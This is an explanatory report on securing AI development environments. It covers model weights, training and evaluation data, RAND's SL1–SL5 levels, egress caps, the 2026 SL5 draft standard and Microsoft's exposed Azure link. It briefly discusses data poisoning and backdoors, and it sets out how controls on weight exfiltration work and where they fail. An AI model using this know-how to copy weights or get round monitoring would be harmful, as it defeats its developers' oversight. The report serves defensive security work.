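# Securing AI development environments: weights, datasets, evaluation sets and undetected breaches

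## What AI development environments hold and why they were guarded less than production

An AI development environment is the set of computers, storage, accounts and tools that a developer uses to build, train and test a model. Production means the systems that serve a finished product to users. Companies that write ordinary software have long protected production most strongly, because it holds customers' records and a failure there stops the business. AI developers seem to have kept this habit, although their development environments hold the trained model, often before its release, as well as the data used to develop it and the tests its makers use to judge it. A thief or saboteur would want these at least as much as anything in production.

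Published advice on the problem is fairly recent. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) outlines how the company protects the supercomputers on which it trains models. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets voluntary requirements for anyone who builds or runs an AI system. One requirement is a full inventory of the developer's assets, which is easiest to draw up by following a model from its first data to its release.

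### From collected data to a released model

Data engineers gather text, images or other records from public websites, outside suppliers and the company's own files, then clean and filter them. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, treats this as a large part of the job. Outsiders can already influence the model at this stage. Some datasets, such as the image collection LAION-400M, contain only the web addresses of the content, and whoever controls one of those addresses can later change what a downloader receives. The filtering software also needs protection. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, point out that people who know how a filter works can write harmful material to get past it.

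In pretraining, a program feeds the data through the model and adjusts the numbers that determine the model's output. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. During training, developers also save copies called checkpoints, each with a record of how well the model was doing. These earlier versions stay in storage, and the late ones are worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. Researchers design the training run, and engineers keep the machines going. They also use a good deal of outside software. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, names the training framework PyTorch and the package manager Conda, and warns that careless handling of such components can open the model to attack.

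The next stage, fine-tuning, uses less material, chosen more deliberately: example answers, human ratings of the model's replies, and code that rewards some outputs over others. Banerjee and Aarne note that most of it comes from private sources, so an attacker would usually need inside access to reach it. They also think companies probably vet it less strictly than text from the open web, though they offer no measurement to support this.

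Then the developer tests the model against evaluation sets. An evaluation set consists of the questions, answers and scoring code used to measure a model, and the developer uses the scores in deciding whether to release it. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to test earlier too, by running automated evaluations at every checkpoint. RAND advises checking the model's code and the test data for tampering at the testing stage.

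Releasing a model mostly means copying the chosen weights into production. Banerjee and Aarne worry that someone could train a doctored version elsewhere and replace the genuine file with it during this step. They recommend that more than one person approve the transfer and that someone independent confirm that the production file matches the approved checkpoint. Most other material stays in the development environment. OWASP notes that training data is usually present only during development, with a few exceptions such as models that keep learning from user input.

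### What each asset needs

Security specialists classify harm to these files by which of three long-established properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read an asset. Integrity means that nobody has changed it without authorisation. Availability, which matters less for what follows, means that a system works when people need it. An asset can lose one of these properties and keep another. For example, stealing a copy of the weights breaches their confidentiality but leaves them intact, while tampering with a public dataset damages its integrity even though there was no secret to reveal.

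| Asset | Need for secrecy | Need for protection against alteration | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and checkpoints | High, unless the developer publishes them | High: the file in production must match the one that people approved | Someone else runs the model, or a doctored copy takes its place |
| Training and fine-tuning datasets | Often high, because of personal data or company secrets; low for public material | High, with provenance for every part | Private records leak, or the model learns from planted examples |
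| Evaluation sets | High, above all towards the model under test and its training data | High, especially for answers and scoring code | The score no longer measures ability |
| Code, configuration and data filters | Usually high | High | Rivals learn the method, or a training run goes wrong unnoticed |
| Passwords, keys and other credentials | Always high | High: nobody should be able to add or widen one unseen | An intruder reaches everything above |

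Integrity is the harder of the two properties to check. The standard way to check a finished file is with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The UK government asks developers to publish hashes for model components that they pass to others. Hashes do not work well during training because the weights are supposed to change all the time, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that this leaves no stable reference to compare against. Saving the full state of the run at every step would help but would probably take too much storage, and they call this an open research problem.

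A hash can prove that a dataset hasn't changed since last month, but not that the data was clean when it arrived. This limit has led to calls for provenance, a verifiable record of where an asset came from and what people and programs have done to it since. Provenance addresses the danger of data poisoning, which means changing training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Poisoning may create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears, so ordinary testing misses it. The UK government's code has developers record at least the source and date of the public data they collect, on the expectation that poisoned data will be discovered after training, "if at all". The record at least lets a developer find out later whether a known attack touched its data.

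Evaluation sets have to be kept out of a model's training data as well as away from outsiders. OWASP gives company secrets and personal data as reasons to keep test data confidential, and those reasons apply to any sensitive file. But if an evaluation set's questions and answers get into the training data, the model can also reproduce them, and a high score then reflects memorization. This can happen without a break-in, for example if an engineer copies the wrong folder into a training set.

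### The rule of separate environments

The rule that development, test and production should be kept apart is older than large AI models. It appears as control 8.31 in ISO 27001 and ISO 27002, the international standards for managing information security and for individual security controls. *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.31 Separation of Development, Test and Production Environments*, by the consultancy High Table, gives the wording as "Development, testing and production environments should be separated and secured." According to High Table, the control is meant to protect production and its data from development and test activities.

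Older policies give the same reason at more length. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Separation of Production and Development Environments* (2008), a policy for the US state's computer systems, says that production needs a stable environment and that stray changes by developers could damage it. Its companion document, *Separate Production and Development Environments*, bars developers from production or restricts them to troubleshooting under recorded supervision, and requires them to use different passwords in each environment. ISMS.online's *ISO 27001 Annex A 8.31*, a software vendor's explanation of the control, likewise says that production holds sensitive real-world data and that developers should keep away from it.

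This works if developers can do their job without real data, and for most software they can. A programmer fixing a tax form needs records in the right format, but the taxpayers in them can be made up. The IRS, the American tax authority, tells agencies that handle tax records to test with dummy data wherever possible. An agency that wants to use real records has to apply, explain its safeguards and, after a one-time test, delete the data and clear the drives. *ISM-1420*, an Australian government control reproduced by myctrl.tools, similarly allows production data into a development environment only if that environment is as secure as production.

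Rule 8.31 calls for environments that are "secured" as well as separate, so it never allowed organizations to leave development unguarded. But with nothing valuable on the development side, they had little reason to spend money there. As a result, the IRS acknowledges, development and test systems often have weaker security settings than production. It considers them a weak link because an intruder can enter at the least protected point and move through the network towards the data. It also accepts that most agencies will not manage to meet its full requirements in a test environment.

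Its guidance also makes an exception for work such as modelling income across the whole population of tax returns, where building a dummy set isn't feasible. For such work, agencies may keep real records in a test system for longer, with approval lasting three years. Machine learning usually needs the same exception, because a model trained on invented records learns the patterns in those records instead of real ones.

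### How AI turns the rule round

OWASP lists the use of real, typically sensitive data in development among the peculiarities of AI. Training requires this data, so companies have to extend the protection they give live systems to development. OWASP considers control 8.31, which separates development from production, only a partial answer. In AI, the sensitive data is typically in development rather than production, the reverse of the usual arrangement, so keeping developers out of production does not protect it.

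Code, configuration and model parameters (OWASP's term for weights) are often critical intellectual property, and someone who alters them can change how the finished model behaves. Much of the outside software in an AI project, such as data-processing libraries, runs in development and may never reach production, so a malicious component can run alongside the training data and weights. Developers may also train a model jointly with other organisations or merge in add-on modules from elsewhere, which means they have to trust more people and machines.

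"Reversal" is a slight overstatement for weights. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that weights have to be online both on the servers that answer users and on research infrastructure, where people use them to make new models. Production still holds released models and whatever customers type into them, so it remains worth attacking. The unreleased models, old checkpoints, most of the training data and the evaluation sets are held only in development. OpenAI ranks unreleased weights as the most important thing to protect on its research infrastructure.

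Official guidance has begun to address these environments. The UK government's code calls for developers to create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls to enforce separation. These environments need guarding because non-public training data should exist only there, which is the opposite of Georgia's reasoning in 2008. The code is voluntary and does not cover academics who build AI systems purely for research. According to OWASP, ISO 27001 does not explicitly deal with development environments. A company that follows the standard will protect them properly if its asset list includes its training data, test data and weights, but otherwise may miss them.

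### Why the protection stayed weaker

An old rule only partly explains why AI development environments were guarded less than production. People who write about AI security give several other reasons, some better supported than others.

The best-documented reason AI development environments were guarded less than production is the nature of the work. OpenAI describes research infrastructure as a "unique security challenge" because experiments are so varied and change so fast. A production service does roughly the same thing every day, so engineers can list what it is allowed to do and block everything else. A research cluster might process images one week and run code written by a model the next. OpenAI says it sometimes has to allow exceptions to its own rules and compensate with other safeguards.

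Wide access is documented too, though less precisely. Banerjee and Aarne observe that even junior researchers and engineers who train models have access to the training pipeline, the data and the weights. OpenAI built a tool to steer its staff towards narrow permissions instead of "broad, generic, and over-permissive roles", which suggests that the broad roles were convenient. Neither source gives the number of people who could read the weights at any company.

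The one clear case of shared credentials comes from OpenAI. In its August 2026 technical report on a breach of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledges that many of its research workloads used the same credential for an internal software service, by design. This case alone is not enough to infer that the whole industry did so. The report also says that research workloads often lack production safeguards, but its examples are classifiers that block dangerous requests and training that makes a model behave, not access controls on files.

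Some habits of data scientists may also have caused their tools to be overlooked. An older edition of OWASP's *Development-time threats* described their environment as "typically outside of the regular application development scope" and noted that the usual checks on outside software typically did not scan what they installed in notebooks, the interactive documents in which they write and run code. OWASP's current introduction no longer places the environment outside that scope, so the older description is not a reliable guide to large AI companies today.

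There is good evidence that security slows research. Banerjee and Aarne describe significant "productivity taxes" and believe that this friction keeps companies from adopting controls. The best figures come from OpenAI, which tightened its security late. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that raising the security of its research environments brought "great cost and delays", including a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models intended for release. Monitoring alone takes computing power equal to roughly a fifth of what the monitored models use. It is reasonable to infer that these burdens led developers to put off protection in earlier years, though none of these sources shows anyone making that decision.

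The argument from incentives is the most interesting explanation for weaker security in development environments, but also the least direct. Banerjee and Aarne note that an outage loses revenue and annoys customers the same day, so companies protect availability without prompting. A poisoned model, however, may keep selling well, and they conclude that market incentives alone are unlikely to fund the research and engineering that integrity needs. They compare integrity with availability, not development with production, but the argument is easy to extend because an intruder who reads files on a training cluster interrupts no service and gives customers nothing to complain about.

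The extension is probably less reliable for theft than for tampering. Losing unreleased weights to a rival harms the developer directly, and a company can see that without customer complaints. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that companies also risk their reputations if someone corrupts their models. Their stronger point may be that confidentiality has a published scale, RAND's security levels (SL1 to SL5, by the strength of attacker a system should withstand), while they found no equivalent for integrity.

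### Least privilege and the case for open access

The usual remedy for wide access is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. At OpenAI in 2024, more than one person had to approve a researcher's request to access storage containing weights, and the permission expired after a set time unless someone renewed it. Programs could send network traffic out of an environment (egress) only to destinations on an approved list. This was meant to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of an environment. OWASP recommends separating the areas for data preparation and training within the development environment, so that access to one doesn't automatically give access to the other.

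Researchers who resist such measures have a serious case. Much of their work is finding out why a model did something unexpected, and the answer may lie in the training data, an old checkpoint or a colleague's configuration file. Least privilege requires them to list in advance what they will need to open, and they cannot do that. OpenAI's own design goals include giving researchers enough access to be "productive and efficient". Even the IRS acknowledges that real data lets testers find gaps that invented data would hide.

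Wide access can also help security, because a mistake or a planted file is easier to spot when many people can look. Banerjee and Aarne recommend splitting the teams that build data filters so that no insider understands the whole pipeline, but they acknowledge that the filters may turn out worse and that the few people who still see everything gain power over the rest. Strict controls also delay safety research. When OpenAI tightened its environments in August 2026, a significant number of workloads had to wait for migration, including safety and alignment work, even though the company gave that work priority.

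Separating read access from write access resolves some of the conflict between openness and security. OWASP mentions application engineers who may need to work with training data but have no need to change it. Giving many people read access and few people write access would preserve most of the openness researchers want while protecting integrity. It would do much less for confidentiality, since anyone who can read a file can usually copy it. The researchers' case for openness is therefore weakest for the weights, because a thief needs only one copy, and considerably stronger for public datasets and the results of past experiments.

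### Exposure, compromise and dwell time

The word "breach" tends to cover several different events. An exposure is a period in which unauthorised access was possible, whether or not anyone used it. A compromise is actual unauthorised access or change. Dwell time runs from the start of a compromise to its detection.

Exposure time and dwell time can differ widely, as an invented example shows. On 1 January, an engineer's mistake makes a storage folder readable to anyone on the internet. On 1 March, a stranger finds it and copies a checkpoint. On 10 April, a colleague notices the download in the logs and closes the folder the same day. The exposure lasts 99 days (in a non-leap year), the compromise begins on the sixtieth day, and the dwell time is 40 days. If the stranger had never found the folder, the exposure would have been the same, but there would have been no compromise.

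In practice, the middle date is often unknown because establishing it requires records of who opened which file. A developer that kept no such records can say how long the files were exposed, but not whether anyone accessed them. The reliability of a company's statement that it found no evidence of access therefore depends on the quality of its logs.

Insiders do not fit this scheme well. An employee who may read the weights for work and copies them for a competitor commits a compromise without any prior exposure in this sense, because the access was authorised. Tampering also fits poorly, because its effects can outlast the exposure. If the stranger altered a dataset instead of copying a checkpoint, closing the folder ends the exposure, but the alteration carries over into every model later trained on that dataset. The dwell time continues through training, evaluation and release until somebody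 traces the model's behaviour back to the data.

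## Protecting model weights: RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the scale from SL1 to SL5 and explains how a developer could keep increasingly capable attackers from stealing a frontier model, meaning one that matches or beats the best models of its day. The report covers only theft, not tampering, poisoned training data or misuse of a model through its normal interface, so a company could reach a high level and still train on a corrupted dataset.

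*Securing AI Model Weights* focuses on weights because a thief gets so much from one file. Rebuilding a frontier model takes data, research and computing power, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Running a stolen copy takes only the model's architecture, which a thief might work out from the weights, and computing power, which the report priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets, because the file can run to terabytes and few people need to read all of it, whereas an engineer can memorize the architecture.

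### How RAND arrived at the levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and most of the others came from government or the security industry. Using the interviews and a review of published cases, the researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or separate ways of getting closer to the weights. Some are everyday crimes, such as using a leaked password or exploiting an unpatched flaw. Others include bribing staff, planting a job candidate and taking over the building by force. The researchers included an attack if they found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

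They also sorted attackers into five classes by resources, and each security level answers one class.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | People and time for one operation | Budget | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | None specified |
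| SL3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders | Ten people, several months; an insider has less money but far more access | Up to $1 million | Two |
| SL4 | Leading state groups on standard operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | Four |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | Eight |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if every other layer has failed.

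The experts then estimated the chance that a single operation by each class of attacker would succeed with each attack against an average technology company with SL1 protection. They scored each chance from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). Bribery scored 1 for amateurs and lone professionals, 4 for syndicates and 5 for a top-priority state operation. Planting a job candidate scored 1 for syndicates and 5 for the strongest states. The authors generally assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the attack it prevents, then adjusted the assignments in further rounds with the experts.

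These scores are less exact than they look. Most experts commented on a minority of the attacks, some gave remarks instead of numbers, and the published figure is what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. The experts gave similar estimates for amateurs and criminals, but their estimates for states varied widely. For attacks specific to AI, they mostly agreed that nobody knew what the scores should be. The estimates for states may well be too low, because RAND's list of attacks is built largely on publicly known cases and will miss some methods. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

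### What each level adds

SL1 is ordinary office security. Staff log in with a second factor, and the company installs updates within a month and records which accounts open the weights. RAND considers this enough to stop only the most trivial attackers.

At SL2, the company stores the weights encrypted on servers, not laptops, and keeps the encryption keys in a separate management system. Employees identify themselves with a physical security key, an outside firm tests the defences, and a qualified person is on call day and night. The company also has to prevent stray copies of the weights or regularly search its network for them. SL2 still assumes that employees are honest, although *Securing AI Model Weights* calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

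At SL3, the company no longer makes that assumption. It checks the background of everyone it hires, and every six months it screens people with access to the weights. It also assumes that outsiders may have a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, so it needs a second layer of defense behind the first. The security team grows to two dozen people or 5 percent of the workforce, whichever is larger. The SL3 measures also include a fake copy of the weights on a badly protected server, which sets off an alarm when someone opens it, though many of the experts thought such bait ineffective.

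SL1 through SL3 rely mainly on good software and strict rules. SL4 enforces the critical limits in hardware, because a leading state may hold many zero-days at once. Meeting SL4 is expensive, and it requires a security team of about 100 people with a veto over product decisions. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the isolation rules, and expects popular machine-learning software to fail the required review because it depends on too many outside packages.

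At SL5, armed guards protect the site and nobody works on the system alone. A lost key cannot be recovered, so the data is lost too. If a production system goes down, staff are not allowed to plug in an outside device to fix it. In 2024, RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible".

### Using the weights without being able to copy them

Most of the controls that would affect researchers' daily work begin at SL3. The company first reduces the copies of the weights to a few in central locations, perhaps one each for training, research and production. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each additional full copy, such as one for a new data centre. The later controls depend on limiting copies, because a thief who finds a forgotten copy on another server can bypass them all.

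The company then removes direct read access, even for people who work with the weights every day. They use a narrow interface instead, and RAND offers three designs. The first permits only functions that the security team has checked, such as sending text in and getting text out. The checking has to be strict, because someone can extract the whole file by repeatedly calling a function that reveals a tiny part of it. The second lets researchers run any code but caps the amount of data that comes out. In the third, researchers work in a room with a computer that has no outside connections, and they can't bring in phones or storage devices.

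RAND acknowledges that none of these designs supports popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings), because that software gives full access to the weights. The isolated room would suit such work but costs more and accommodates fewer people. RAND would let 100 people run their own code under an output cap, 50 use the isolated room and 20 copy the weights. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought that unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile.

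At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, which protects against a single bribed employee or stolen account. The rule gives no protection if somebody can bypass it with an emergency override or by opening the files directly, and RAND considers closing such gaps critical. An intruder who controls two employees' computers could also propose a change and approve it overnight, so SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours in which other people can see the change and block it. Neither rule helps much if the second person approves without reviewing the change.

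Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit but not in use, because a processor has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during use. The manufacturer builds a sealed area into the chip that the rest of the machine cannot read, even with an administrator's account. The decryption key originates in this area and never leaves it. Only code that the company has reviewed and digitally signed can run there, and that code outputs only the model's answer. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this mattered, but in mid-2024 the versions for AI chips weren't ready for production and gave no protection against someone with physical access to the chip.

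### What an egress limit can and can't do

An egress limit takes advantage of the size of the weights. A model with one trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 8 × 10^12 bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (10^9 bits) per second can copy the file in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit (10^6 bits) per second, the same copy takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

Ninety-three days gives defenders time to notice if somebody is monitoring. RAND suggests far stricter limits. At SL3, researchers running their own code could take out less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. At SL4, all of a protected system's connections together could carry 5 percent per year. For the trillion-parameter model, 5 percent per year is about 13 kilobits per second, slower than most dial-up modems of the 1990s.

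But a thief may not need the whole file. Models still work decently with four bits per parameter, which halves the file in this example. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each answer, even a quarter of its weights might be useful. The authors recommend planning as if the file were a tenth of its real size or smaller.

| Outgoing limit | Full copy (1 TB) | Four-bit copy (500 GB) | A tenth of the file (100 GB) |
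|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| 5 percent of the weights per year | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| 1 percent of the weights per year | 100 years | 50 years | 10 years |

Some of the report's other examples are too generous for a model of this size. It suggests that each approved researcher might get 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. Together, those accounts could take out 600 GB a year, more than a full four-bit copy of the weights. The SL5 allowance of 50 GB a month from an isolated network adds up to the same amount, although several people must approve each of those transfers. These figures would suit a much larger model, and RAND says that even the 5 percent figure needs more research.

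A strict output limit also restricts ordinary business. If a token takes about four bytes, 13 kilobits per second is roughly 400 tokens per second for the whole protected system, enough for a few dozen customers at most. The developer could add more protected systems, but a thief could use each one's output allowance too. This may explain the "heated debate" that RAND reports, in which some experts called output limits incredibly useful and others called them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. Both could be right about different systems, since a research cluster can work with far less output than a public chatbot.

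A network limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive, which is why the higher levels add guards and ban personal devices. It also does not stop an insider whose job includes making full copies. The authors acknowledge that the approach might stop being workable if much smaller models became dangerous.

### The 2026 draft standard for SL5

Several of the SL5 measures in the 2024 report required equipment that nobody had built. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have started to turn those and the other SL5 measures into specifications. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Security staff at AI companies advised them, including the heads of security at OpenAI and Fluidstack, a data-centre firm, though being credited in the draft doesn't imply endorsement. They want a developer to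 be able to choose SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and reach it within six months, so this first version concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

In this design, the developer's SL5 network has no connection to the outside world. Programs can work on the weights directly only inside smaller "weight enclaves" within that network. Staff can't write and try out code in the enclaves, and have to test and sign every program before it runs there. AI models write and run their own experiments in confined parts of the wider network, where code can run without full human review. Hardware caps the data leaving each enclave, so the limit holds even if the other defences fail and nobody notices the theft. Any two-person approval involving the weights must include at least one specially vetted custodian.

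Each enclave has to stay in a single building, and any transfer too big for the capped connection is carried on an encrypted drive. Developers now spread some training across distant sites, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that the single-building requirement might become infeasible. They list this as an open question and ask for ideas.

The 2026 draft also assumes a different kind of company than RAND did. RAND expected an SL5 developer to keep serving customers, with the weights locked inside tamper-proof devices that did not yet exist. The draft mainly considers a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and whose best models are worth more inside the company than on sale. The network supports internal use and has no publicly accessible parts. This makes the weights easier to protect, but it leaves open how a company could sell access to the same model.

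Chips remain a weak point. The draft calls for an AI chip that can protect its own memory even when an intruder controls the computer around it. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks still depend on the computer's main processor, and Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial designs leave physical attacks out of their threat models. Current chips also can't stop someone from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data. The draft describes two possible remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a research design that removes the need to trust the main processor. The other is to run only blocks of code that the developer has checked both alone and in combination. New chip features take years, so developers would need to approach manufacturers well before they need SL5.

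This work has wider support. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank what the field should do next. It ranked confidential computing fourth by importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security testing and could profit from some of the recommendations. The conflict matters less for the two hardware items because Irregular's business is testing and auditing.

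### Whether a company can keep out a state

The experts in the 2024 study disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND took a position between them, arguing that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice can't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, but that further development might make this possible.

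Past breaches support the pessimists. American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft all invested heavily in security and still suffered serious breaches. A ten-year-old AI company is unlikely to do better by putting more effort into the same measures.

The best reply is that almost nobody needs to read a weight file, whereas an intelligence agency has to let thousands of people read its documents. RAND points to the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, which use highly sensitive private keys to provide a service at scale. It thinks that protecting weights with specialised hardware, as these organisations do with their keys, would be far more robust than RAND's other proposals. The comparison is limited because such a key is tiny and does one simple job, while a large model runs across many chips that have to exchange data constantly.

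People may prove harder to secure than machines. The draft standard ranks staff in five tiers of vetting and monitoring, which it describes as the closest private companies can feasibly come to government clearance. It expresses doubt that this will be enough, which the 2024 bribery scores support, and raises the question of whether companies will need government help or new legal powers.

SL5 therefore seems a reasonable engineering goal for a developer that keeps its most sensitive model off the internet and has a government's help with vetting. The pessimists are probably right about companies that want neither condition. The definition requires only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

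### What developers have promised and what the law requires

Companies have adopted parts of this framework, usually choosing for themselves how to apply it. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended protection roughly equal to SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model could do.

Anthropic gave more detail in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" protections. ASL-3 is a level on the company's own AI safety scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth. It designed them mainly to stop non-state attackers. A policy revision earlier that month had also removed sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 must cover, whereas SL3 is meant to stop insiders, including senior researchers.

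Outsiders have little evidence with which to check such claims. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave none of them an overall grade above C+ in 2025, but its grades cover much more than security. RAND thought that many organisations already had many of the lower-level measures in place, but it didn't name those organisations. RAND also offers the levels for calibration and not as a compliance standard, so they don't come with a certificate.

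The law mostly leaves the choice of level to the company. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the buildings and machines that hold them. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. The code's measures resemble the SL3 and SL4 lists: a register of every place that holds the weights, encryption, hardened interfaces, and confidential computing where available.

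California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. This requirement applies directly to development environments, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. A company with weak protection could therefore comply by describing it accurately.

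### The record of stolen weights

RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and a copy soon appeared online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed a leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to someone outside the company, so better protection of its own research systems would not have prevented the leak.

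The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is consistent with the two leaks only if "theft" means taking weights that the developer hadn't shared with anyone. The finding doesn't cover 2026, and it is weak evidence of safety even for earlier years, because a developer with poor logs may never learn of a theft. The best-known insider theft at an AI company involved Google's confidential documents about chips and software, not weights.

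### Getting the same thing without the weights

A rival may be able to avoid stealing weights by using distillation, in which it trains its own model on another model's answers, collected through the public interface like any customer. RAND's list of 38 attacks includes both distillation and extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the weights from a model's responses. Protecting the stored weights file does not prevent either attack. SL3 calls for monitoring that detects and blocks suspicious patterns of questions.

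Distillation is in some ways a poor substitute for stealing weights. The imitator still needs a capable model and the computing power to train it, and ends up with only an approximation. More importantly, the imitator can only copy a model it can query. If developers keep their strongest models for internal research, as the SL5 draft predicts, imitators will be limited to released models, and the unreleased weights will become more attractive to thieves. Distillation therefore weakens the case for spending heavily to protect a model's weights much more when the model has been released.

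Attackers could also steal the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND framework to cover them. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements reduced the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance by half about every eight months. A stolen training method is useful only to a thief with the data, computing power and engineers to apply it, but it can improve every model that thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide a single model that is ready to use.

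The July 2026 report draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts and lists 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including coaxing information out of someone in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning secrets from former employees. The experts worried most about human sources, above all employees who give something away by accident at a conference or a party. Egress limits don't stop these leaks, since some of the most valuable ideas in the field are short enough to explain in a phone call.

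Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization, or dividing the work so that few people know a complete method. Their five insight security levels apply this more strictly at each step. The first two add little to good company practice, and the third adds formal classification of information and a programme against insider threats. The top two could restrict where researchers travel, whom they talk to and whether they can work from home. A company may reasonably choose different levels for different assets, such as the fourth for its weights and only the second for its methods.

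Researchers would probably resist these limits more than limits on the weights, because their work requires discussing methods. Dividing staff into separate teams also isn't enough, since an AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase could show one team's methods to another team that isn't allowed to see them.

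## Research systems left open: Microsoft and Ray clusters

Even the weakest attackers on RAND's scale can get into a system that is already open. Between 2020 and 2025, outsiders could enter research and test systems at Microsoft, and a great many clusters running the AI software Ray, without defeating any serious defence. In two of the three cases, they could directly reach AI models or research files. In the third, intruders working for a state started from an ordinary test account.

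### The link to 38 terabytes

In July 2020, a team in Microsoft's AI research division posted a link on GitHub for downloading image-recognition models stored on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Nearly three years later, researchers from the cloud security company Wiz found the link while searching the internet for misconfigured storage. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link gave access to the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files.

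Microsoft calls this kind of Azure link a shared access signature. Ordinarily, users log in to a storage service, which then checks their permissions. A signed link instead includes the permissions in its web address, which specifies what files the holder can access, what they can do with them and when access expires. The address ends with a signature made with the account's secret key. If the signature is valid, anyone with the link can use those permissions. A storage account can therefore look private in its settings while being accessible to everyone who reads a web page containing the link.

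The person who makes the link chooses its limits. A public download needs only read access to one folder, but Microsoft's link gave "full control" of the entire account.

Wiz found that the private files included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords for Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages from 359 employees. Wiz does not mention unreleased models or evaluation sets, and the 38-terabyte total does not indicate how sensitive the files were. The passwords and keys were probably the most dangerous part, since they might have given an attacker access to other systems.

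Full control also meant that a visitor could delete or overwrite files. The models were public, but they were in a format that can carry executable code. An attacker could have replaced one with a doctored copy, and people who followed Microsoft's download instructions would then have run the attacker's code on their computers. A read-only link would have prevented this, although it would still have exposed the private files. Published hashes would also have helped, provided Microsoft kept them somewhere the link didn't reach.

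According to Wiz's timeline, the link first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, somebody extended it to 6 October 2051. The timing suggests that the download had stopped working and a researcher fixed it. The expiry date was the only control that could have ended the exposure without anyone noticing the mistake. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. The exposure lasted 1,069 days if the 2020 version of the link had the same permissions as the one Wiz tested.

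Azure's administrators could not have looked the link up. A user's browser fetches the account key and signs the link on the user's machine, so Azure doesn't record the link's creation or keep a list of existing links. Administrators can pay extra to log the use of links, but they have to turn logging on for each storage account, and unused links never appear in the log. Cancelling one link of this type means replacing the key, which also cancels every other link signed with it, including legitimate ones that the administrator may not know about.

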